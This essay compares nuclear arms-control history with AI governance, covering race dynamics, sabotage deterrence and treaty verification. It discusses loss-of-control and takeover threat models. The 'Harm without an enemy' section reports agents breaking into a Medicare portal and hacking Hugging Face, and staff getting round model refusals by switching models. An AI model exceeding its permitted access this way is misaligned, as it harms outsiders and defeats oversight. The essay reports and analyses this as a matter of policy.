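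Hobson and Corry criticize an earlier article by Sears that proposed the survival of humanity as a framework for security policy. They doubt that anyone can speak for humanity, and worry about powerful states presenting their own interests as everybody's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which referred to all mankind but let five governments keep their bombs, is a fair example. Such interests do not make the danger less real, but they do make a great power's talk of humanity weak evidence that it has put humanity first.

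### Too early or too late

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, gives more weight to timing than Sears did. It applies the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change course while a technology is new but do not yet agree on what harm it will do. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances have grown up around the technology, and changing course is hard.

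The bomb seems to fit this pattern. In 1946 the United States had only a few bombs, but many people doubted that such weapons could end civilization. By the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev both accepted the danger, thousands of warheads protected West Germany and other American allies.

The weak point is the idea that control was once easy. Dismantling a few bombs would have been easy, but getting Stalin to accept inspectors and Congress to end the monopoly would not. A theory from Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, deals with this better. It holds that uncertainty and unequal capabilities make cooperation on a new technology very hard from the start, and that both problems ease with time, but by then lock-in has reduced what governments can change. Rabitz concludes in a summary for the British International Studies Association that it will quite often be either too early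 or too late for a good agreement.

The hydrogen bomb is a better example of a missed early chance than the atomic bomb, since neither side had a monopoly to protect when Truman decided to pursue it in January 1950. Leaders did not accept how dangerous the weapon was until after they had tested it. By the time Malenkov warned of the end of civilization in March 1954, both countries already had large programmes. Stalin might well have refused an early agreement or cheated on it anyway, as Sakharov thought.

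The 2026 article also offers a reason why governments stay with deterrence after they understand the danger. People alive today get most of the benefit, while most of the expected cost falls on later generations and on other countries. Take the 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war used earlier. It adds up to 39% over a century, but to only about 4% over the eight years that a president can normally serve:

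1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04.

Each president can reasonably accept a 4% risk to keep the peace, but over a century those risks could add up to disaster even if no president is careless. *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (Rendall 2007) makes a similar moral argument and concludes that Russia and the United States should make deep cuts, while countries without the bomb should not acquire it.

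Voters do not seem to make this calculation deliberately. In a 1986 study, the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues tried to explain why so few Americans named nuclear war among the country's biggest problems, even though many thought it could kill them. People saw it as a worry for the distant future, unlike unemployment or inflation, and thought they could do nothing about it. Respondents to the Cornell survey had said much the same forty years earlier.

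Lock-in has been only partial, however. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The world's stockpile has fallen from more than 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The United States and Russia have undone most of the build-up, though neither has come close to giving up its last thousand or so warheads.

### The idea that the world will go on

The Russian scholars Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, attribute the failures to how modern people think about time. Governments normally assume that their states will last indefinitely, and the whole system of sovereign states rests on the same assumption. A warning that the bomb may end human history contradicts it. The obvious remedy is some authority above the states, so the warning becomes a challenge to the system.

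Officials who work within that system tend to respond by "eternalizing" the threat, or treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this in the debate over atomic energy in the 1940s and again in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. An earlier article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), describes a dilemma. If people come to believe that humanity's time may be limited, they will push for a world hierarchy. If they do not, the severity of the danger stays hidden and nuclear war becomes more likely.

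This helps explain why so many officials moved from calling the bomb a mortal danger to managing it. Attlee, for example, started a British bomb programme within eighteen months of his secret warning. It may also explain why arms control seemed more respectable than disarmament, since the aim of arms control is only to keep the next year as safe as the last.

But the system of sovereign states was much the same in 1946 as in 1963, so it cannot explain why one proposal failed and the other succeeded. It can only explain why none of the successful proposals went further. An official might also expect deterrence to last simply because it had worked so far. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would need to find officials who had good evidence that deterrence was about to fail and still assumed it would last.

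### The 1980s as a check

Whoever chose the table's rows already knew about the events in them, so the table needs testing on a case it leaves out. The early 1980s offer a test. US-Soviet relations were bad, the two arsenals were roughly equal, and the weapon framing had more public support in the United States than ever before.

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement each could verify. Up to a million people marched for a freeze in New York in June 1982, and that November it won referendums in eight of the nine states that held them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October. In December, five scientists including Carl Sagan published the theory of nuclear winter in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from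 burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land for months, even in countries no bomb had hit. Later models produced a milder effect, and scientists still disagree about its size.

The freeze campaign had famous advocates, a vivid danger and about 70% support in most polls, but it did not get a freeze, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984. This fits the table, since the administration insisted that nobody could verify a halt to weapons production and that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

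Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In November he and Reagan jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan had used since 1982. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Reagan would not confine research on his planned missile defence to the laboratory. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

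The INF Treaty fits the table quite well. Each country still had thousands of long-range warheads, so deterrence survived, and the Reykjavik summit had failed where the two leaders tried to go beyond deterrence. The treaty did not require them to destroy the nuclear explosives inside the missiles, although the Soviet delegates of 1947 had wanted nuclear weapons destroyed.

The 1980s suggest that the table is wrong or incomplete on two points. It treats verification as a fixed property of a measure. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. Stalin and Khrushchev would never have allowed this. Sensors had improved, but the main change was that Gorbachev had less to hide, or cared less about hiding it. NSC 68 had said that effective inspection would require a change in the Soviet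 system, and events supported it on this point. But the change took 37 years, longer than Nitze's group had expected, and the two arsenals grew by tens of thousands of warheads in that time.

The table also has no row for leaders, and Sears's theory accounts for them better. Parity and the main weapons were already in place in 1983, but the two sides did not reach an agreement until 1987. In the meantime, Moscow had a new leader, and Reagan had learned, to his surprise, that many Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of an American attack.

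Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Lawrence Wittner gives it a large share of the credit, and Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), shows that American and Soviet scientists helped persuade Gorbachev to stop testing and accept foreign instruments near his test site. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. But he said this long after the event, and at the time he was also trying to rescue a failing economy. Sears counted nuclear winter among the more successful warnings, which seems generous because its influence is hard to separate from everything else that pushed Gorbachev the same way.

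### How much six cases can prove

Six episodes are very few for testing six conditions. Suppose that a condition has no effect at all and is present in any given episode with a probability of one half. It will still be present in all three treaty episodes one time in eight. With six such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them looks necessary by luck is

1 − (7/8)⁶ ≈ 0.55.

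A comparison of this size is therefore slightly more likely than not to produce at least one false "necessary" condition. The entries marked "disputed" increase this risk, because anyone who knows the result can easily settle them to fit it. The 1963 comparison between two versions of the test ban is more reliable than the rest of the table because so much else stayed the same.

The choice of episodes also matters, because all six are famous and involved a serious proposal. A fuller study would include smaller agreements, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and proposals that were never adopted, such as Poland's 1957 plan to ban nuclear weapons from Central Europe.

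The episodes were not independent either. The detection methods that experts discussed in 1958 were available to the negotiators in 1963, and the test ban prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of the same people took part for decades. Nitze wrote NSC 68, helped negotiate the ABM Treaty and led the American delegation to the first INF talks. Governments also studied their own failures. In 1972 Congress published Wu's history of the Baruch Plan, with a foreword recommending it as preparation for the next round of missile talks. If negotiators learned from what went wrong in 1946, the failure of the Baruch Plan helped cause later successes, which a table listing the episodes side by side cannot show.

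## China or AI as the threat: what the nuclear record suggests

A nuclear bomb destroys a city only if somebody uses it or it goes off by accident. An AI system can choose its own steps towards a goal, so a very capable one might do enormous damage that neither its owner nor its owner's enemies wanted. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this danger loss of control and note that nuclear weapons need people to operate them.

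In 1946 an American could reasonably feel safe while only the United States had the bomb. An American monopoly on advanced AI would offer the same reassurance only if American companies could control the AI they built. If they could not, even someone who cared only about American security would have reason to fear American AI.

For AI, the threat is China in the rival framing and the technology itself in the weapon framing, though "weapon" is a rather poor fit because most people use AI for ordinary work. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which does not yet exist. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase means much less in its statements.

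### Should the United States try to win?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly. He thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He also thought China could compete, especially if it stole the files that make up an American model, so he wanted the United States and its allies to stay well ahead.

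He did care about loss of control. One of his main reasons for wanting a large lead was that it would let Americans slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on safety, which would be too risky with China two months behind. He also thought that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a deal.

Sears's theory holds that fear of a rival tends to draw attention away from warnings about threats to all of humanity. If so, an influential essay that presents China as the threat makes joint restraint less likely, whatever its author thinks about safety. Officials who believe that national survival depends on winning will also find it hard to slow down later.

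The nuclear record gives this reply some support. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs cited the American lead as a reason not to pause testing, but in 1963 the lead helped persuade them to accept the test ban. So a lead can be used as an argument for or against restraint. Neither case tests Aschenbrenner's claim directly, because nobody in 1954 thought American hydrogen bombs might escape American control.

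### What winning is worth

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other country, and that governments know this. They see three dangers in a race:

1. China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, since success would leave China at America's mercy.
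2. A system able to defeat every army would be a catastrophe if its developers lost control of it. It could probably gain such an advantage only by improving very fast, which would leave little time to make it safe.
3. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow Americans, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

They do not assume that governments care about humanity. In one of their examples, Washington sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence will escape control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that only wants to survive will therefore build one, even at the risk of human extinction. By the same reasoning, it will hold back if an agreement cuts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

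Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their argument requires the racer to get 2 and the other country 0, although their printed table seems to have these two numbers the wrong way round. Let *p* be the chance, in Washington's opinion, that China will hold back. Washington does better by holding back if

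10*p* > 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. A president who thinks that American engineers can control the system, and that American institutions will survive it, might value winning alone at 9, which raises the required confidence to 50%. If winning alone is worth 10 or more, no amount of confidence in China makes holding back the better choice. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is therefore about whether winning would be safe for the winner.

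The nuclear analogy may mislead people on this point. The United States won the race for the atomic bomb and was the only nuclear power for four years, during which it did not lose control of its bombs. If loss of control is a serious possibility with AI, someone who thinks of AI as another Manhattan Project is likely to overestimate the value of winning. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

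### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both an American dash for dominance and a voluntary halt. They think satellites would easily spot a secret government project in the desert, and China would respond before it succeeded. A halt would fail, in their view, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped.

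"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that governments will rely on threats of sabotage instead. A country that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to assume that its rivals would disable the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also recommends keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and making more of those chips in the United States.

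Their strategy combines the two framings. They list rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as separate threats, but sabotage addresses both rival states and uncontrolled AI. China would not need to know whether an American superintelligence would obey Washington or escape human control, because either would be a reason to stop it.

But unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, this kind threatens an attack before the dangerous system exists. Each government therefore has to judge how close its rival is to building one, and a mistake could start a war. The arrangement is more stable than it looks in one respect. A data centre is as exposed as a bomber on an open airfield, but the victim would still have its missiles and hackers after losing it, and so could hit back. That would change if AI became the best means of sabotage, because whoever struck first would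 then disarm the other side.

The historical evidence that great powers would carry out such threats is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American officials seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and it did not attack the Soviet programme when only America had the bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran was far weaker than the countries suspected of making it.

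Hendrycks and colleagues are more persuasive on how rivalry affects tolerance for risk. They compare an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They report that before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

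### A prediction that may come true because people make it

Aschenbrenner assumes that the national security agencies will soon play a leading part in AI, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Leicht questions this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions from companies and civilian officials to security agencies, which is narrower than winning an audience's acceptance of emergency measures.

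Writing in spring 2025, he saw little such movement. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small. President Trump had presented a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI almost entirely as a civilian project. The Chinese Communist Party controlled AI companies less tightly than its military contractors.

Leicht also noticed that many people who predicted a security takeover stood to gain from one. Leading developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Defence contractors would get more work. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who opposed regulating a commercial product would agree to regulate a strategic one. He thought that as more people prepared for a takeover, they would help bring it about.

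The nuclear record supports his warning about the harms well. He expected officials to dismiss outside experts for lacking secret information, and thought secrecy would be very hard to undo. Officials dismissed scientists without clearance on those grounds in the hydrogen bomb debate, and the public could not debate the decision before Truman made it. But the bomb is a poor test of the self-fulfilling part of his argument, because the Army ran the project almost from the start.

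Security officials had become much more involved in AI by the end of 2026. This fits Leicht's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models had become much more powerful. Only the officials' private records could show whether essays and predictions had influenced their thinking.

### Relations and the balance of power in 2026

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are close to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise paying more attention to how people reacted and reasoned along the way than to how things ended. The conditions that helped nuclear agreements are likewise best used as a guide to what might help or obstruct an AI agreement.

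Relations between Washington and Beijing were good enough for talks in 2026. In May the White House echoed a Chinese phrase, "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI regulation that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

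In New York in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts it with Trump's public statements. He told the United Nations that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote before his summit with Xi that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was.

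The summit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which also did not limit weapons. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

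Neither country has a monopoly to defend, and they disagree about who is ahead. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If both governments expect their position to improve, both have a reason to wait. Forecasts like Bessent's also deserve some caution. Groves based his twenty-year forecast partly on a Soviet uranium shortage that was real but did not cause a long delay. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 suggested that a shortage of chips need not cause one either.

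In these respects 2026 looks more like 1963 than 1946. The United States has a lead without a monopoly, and the two governments can negotiate while they compete. The nuclear record suggests that such conditions make an agreement possible, but not that they are enough to produce one.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

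In the Chinese version, reported by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but Xiong does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

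Bessent used both framings in the same interview. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and also that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

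By the test used for the bomb, both governments have taken the first step, because their leaders describe uncontrolled AI, including their own, as a danger. There is no public evidence that either has gone further by putting this danger ahead of the rivalry or giving up something its armed forces wanted. The Shenzhen agreement could require such a sacrifice if it stopped a commander from using a faster autonomous system, but nobody outside the two governments can yet tell whether it would.

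### Harm without an enemy

Fallout was hard to fit into a framing that treated a rival country as the threat, because American tests harmed Americans. Some AI incidents in 2026 were hard to fit for a similar reason: they involved no foreign enemy. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of these agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident unacceptable.

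These cases are good evidence that an AI system can harm outsiders when no government or criminal has told it to, but much weaker evidence that a future system could threaten everyone's survival. The evidence from fallout had a similar limit, since strontium-90 in milk showed that testing did harm but not that a nuclear war would happen.

The Medicare breach also exposes a weakness in the new channel between Washington and Beijing. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and Washington could have reassured them only if it knew what had happened. The hotline connected the people who commanded the weapons, but an AI incident may begin inside a company, so the new channel will work only if companies tell their governments quickly.

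Other incidents can support either framing. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff tried to defend the company with American models but were blocked by the models' safeguards, so they used a freely available Chinese model instead. The Chinese model helped to stop an attack by American ones, whereas Bessent's warning about cyberattacks treated Chinese models as the threat.

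These incidents probably did not cause the talks. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May, when the public could have known about only a few of the incidents. The incidents may have affected what the two governments discussed, since the governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents rather than one for arms limits.

### Warnings from the people who sell it

On 23 September the heads of two leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Amodei suggested beginning with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that others were keeping their promises, and finally a worldwide alert system. Altman called for shared incident reports. He said his company had slowed its work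 before and would do so again.

Like Amodei and Altman, the atomic scientists warned about something they had built. But most of the scientists had no commercial stake in the bomb, and many had left the project by the end of 1945. Amodei's and Altman's companies compete with each other and with Chinese companies. Roytburg points out that the rules the two men want, with extensive testing and verification, would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet. Delangue told the Council that the bigger risk was letting a few companies and countries control AI.

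A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a financial interest. Altman's remark about slowing down even weakens an argument that usually helps his industry, that no company can risk stopping. But a financial interest gives officials an easy reason to doubt the speaker, as the suspicion of disloyalty did in the 1950s.

Amodei has also used both framings. In a 2024 essay he wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote that phrase as a reason for China to feel threatened. In 2026 he told the Security Council that no nation could manage AI alone. The two positions are consistent if he wants an agreement negotiated from strength, which is roughly what Acheson wanted in 1950. That approach took decades to produce deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

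Scientists' warnings put nuclear restraint on the agenda, but the treaties of 1963 and 1972 needed the consent of the armed forces. No comparable group of American generals has publicly supported limits on AI. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities, support from company executives is unlikely to be enough to secure such limits.

### Secrecy

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team in contact with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in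 cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to their findings but did not announce a pause.

The request makes sense under either framing. A method of breaking common codes would endanger everyone who uses a bank or a telephone, no matter who discovered it. The NSA might also want to keep such a method from China, or use it itself. The reports don't establish which reason mattered more.

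The scientists of 1945 would have asked how long the secret could last. Finding a mathematical weakness in a code requires no uranium, so another laboratory with a good model may find the same one. Secrecy could still be worthwhile until the vulnerable codes are replaced. Code-breaking differs in this respect from the bomb, against which the scientists saw no defence.

### What could a treaty check?

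The two main proposals differ on verification. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty to halt dangerous AI would be unenforceable because there is no way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because building superintelligence would probably require huge data centres that satellites can see.

Katzke and Futerman base their argument partly on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that inspectors can check a technology fairly safely if its military form looks different from its civilian form and it is not used throughout the economy and armed forces. Long-range missiles meet both conditions quite well, but general AI meets neither, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all general AI to fail. They think a superintelligence project would stand out, and they want a treaty limited to such projects.

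That distinction has become harder to draw. The leading companies build their most capable general models for sale, and the same model may write software, search for weaknesses in it and do AI research. Satellite images can show that a data centre is large and uses a lot of power, but not what its chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman concede that their plan would be in trouble if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Watching data centres in China would also miss models that Chinese companies trained on chips rented abroad, a practice the United States has restricted.

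Inspectors therefore need some way to look inside without learning too much. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six partly independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Using several together could make cheating hard even if one failed. But much of the equipment had not been built or tested against a determined cheat. New tests could undermine such plans, as they undermined the Geneva experts' estimates in 1958.

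The Shenzhen agreement would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. No instrument can detect from abroad whether an officer really considered an AI system's advice or just pressed a button. The 1972 biological weapons treaty shows that a promise nobody can check can fail when one side expects the other to cheat. Such a promise may still be useful if both armed forces have their own reasons to keep it, and most commanders presumably do not want their weapons to start a war without their approval.

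### Is there an AI equivalent of deterrence?

The nuclear treaties left both sides able to retaliate, and a country sure of that ability gained little safety from more weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such levelling off in the military value of AI, and it is still hard to say how much AI would be enough. A government that doesn't know may regard any limit as a risk to its survival.

Existing nuclear weapons may provide part of one. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI could give one country complete military superiority only if it undermined the other's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how it might do so, for example by finding submarines, locating mobile missile launchers or improving missile defences. An agreement against these uses would resemble the ABM Treaty, which also protected each side's ability to retaliate. Governments that relied on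 deterrence could support it without trusting each other.

Verification would be the main obstacle. Satellites could count missile defence sites in 1972, but software that searches for submarines might run on ordinary chips. Such an agreement would also do nothing about loss of control, since an AI system that escaped human control might do great harm without defeating anyone's submarines. The nuclear record is therefore more useful for preventing a war over AI than for keeping AI under control.

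### Two American measures of June 2026

Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement contained both framings, and so did American AI policy in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Testing a model before release makes sense if the model is dangerous in anyone's hands, though early access could also help the government compete with China.

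On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company withdrew the models but said the government's rationale was wrong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

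The order's terms fit the framing in which a rival is the threat, because they allowed Americans to keep using models that were denied to everyone else. The order applied that framing unusually broadly, treating a British engineer in California the same as an official in Beijing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had similarly cut off the British. But Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too, so for more than two weeks the order had the effect that someone worried about the models themselves would have wanted.

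The stated reasons for the export restrictions do not establish whether officials saw China or the models themselves as the threat. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted them after reviewing national security concerns, which could mean concerns about either. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's complaint about the rationale, unless officials gave the company a reason that they did not state publicly or in detail.

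Zafar also notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If that dispute was the real cause, the order had little to do with either framing. Baruch's changes to the mining rules were similar, because they mostly protected property. Until officials publish their reasons, the order shows only that a government can quickly stop the sale of a leading AI model.

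### How the comparison has changed since 2021

In their March 2021 study, Zaidi and Dafoe listed differences between early nuclear technology and AI. Later events have made several of them outdated.

| Difference, as they saw it in 2021 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies develop AI and will probably continue whatever governments do | Companies still lead, but a government order took two leading models off the market |
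| AI is mostly public and international, while the bomb was secret | Less true. Free models are still widely available, but companies keep some results secret and the NSA has reportedly asked for more secrecy |
| AI already has great economic value and is easier to acquire | Still true, and more important than in 2021 |
| The dangers of AI are subtle or seem fantastic | Partly overtaken. Agents have broken into real systems, but a catastrophe remains a forecast |
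| Accidents with AI are harder to prevent | Still true, and the published incidents support it |
| AI is harder to verify | Still true, though researchers have proposed ways to monitor chips |
| No limit to AI's military value is in sight | Still true |
| AI may not produce a shocking example before governments negotiate | Still true. Nothing has happened on the scale of Hiroshima |
| Today's great powers have less directly opposed interests than the Cold War powers | More doubtful, given the contest over chips and military AI |

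Most of the changes make AI more like the bomb, with more secrecy, more government involvement and a sharper rivalry. The main exception is the published incidents, which give people a reason to fear AI regardless of what China does. Most of the remaining differences make AI harder to control by treaty. Governments want to keep using it throughout their economies, and they cannot count copies of a model the way they counted missile launchers.
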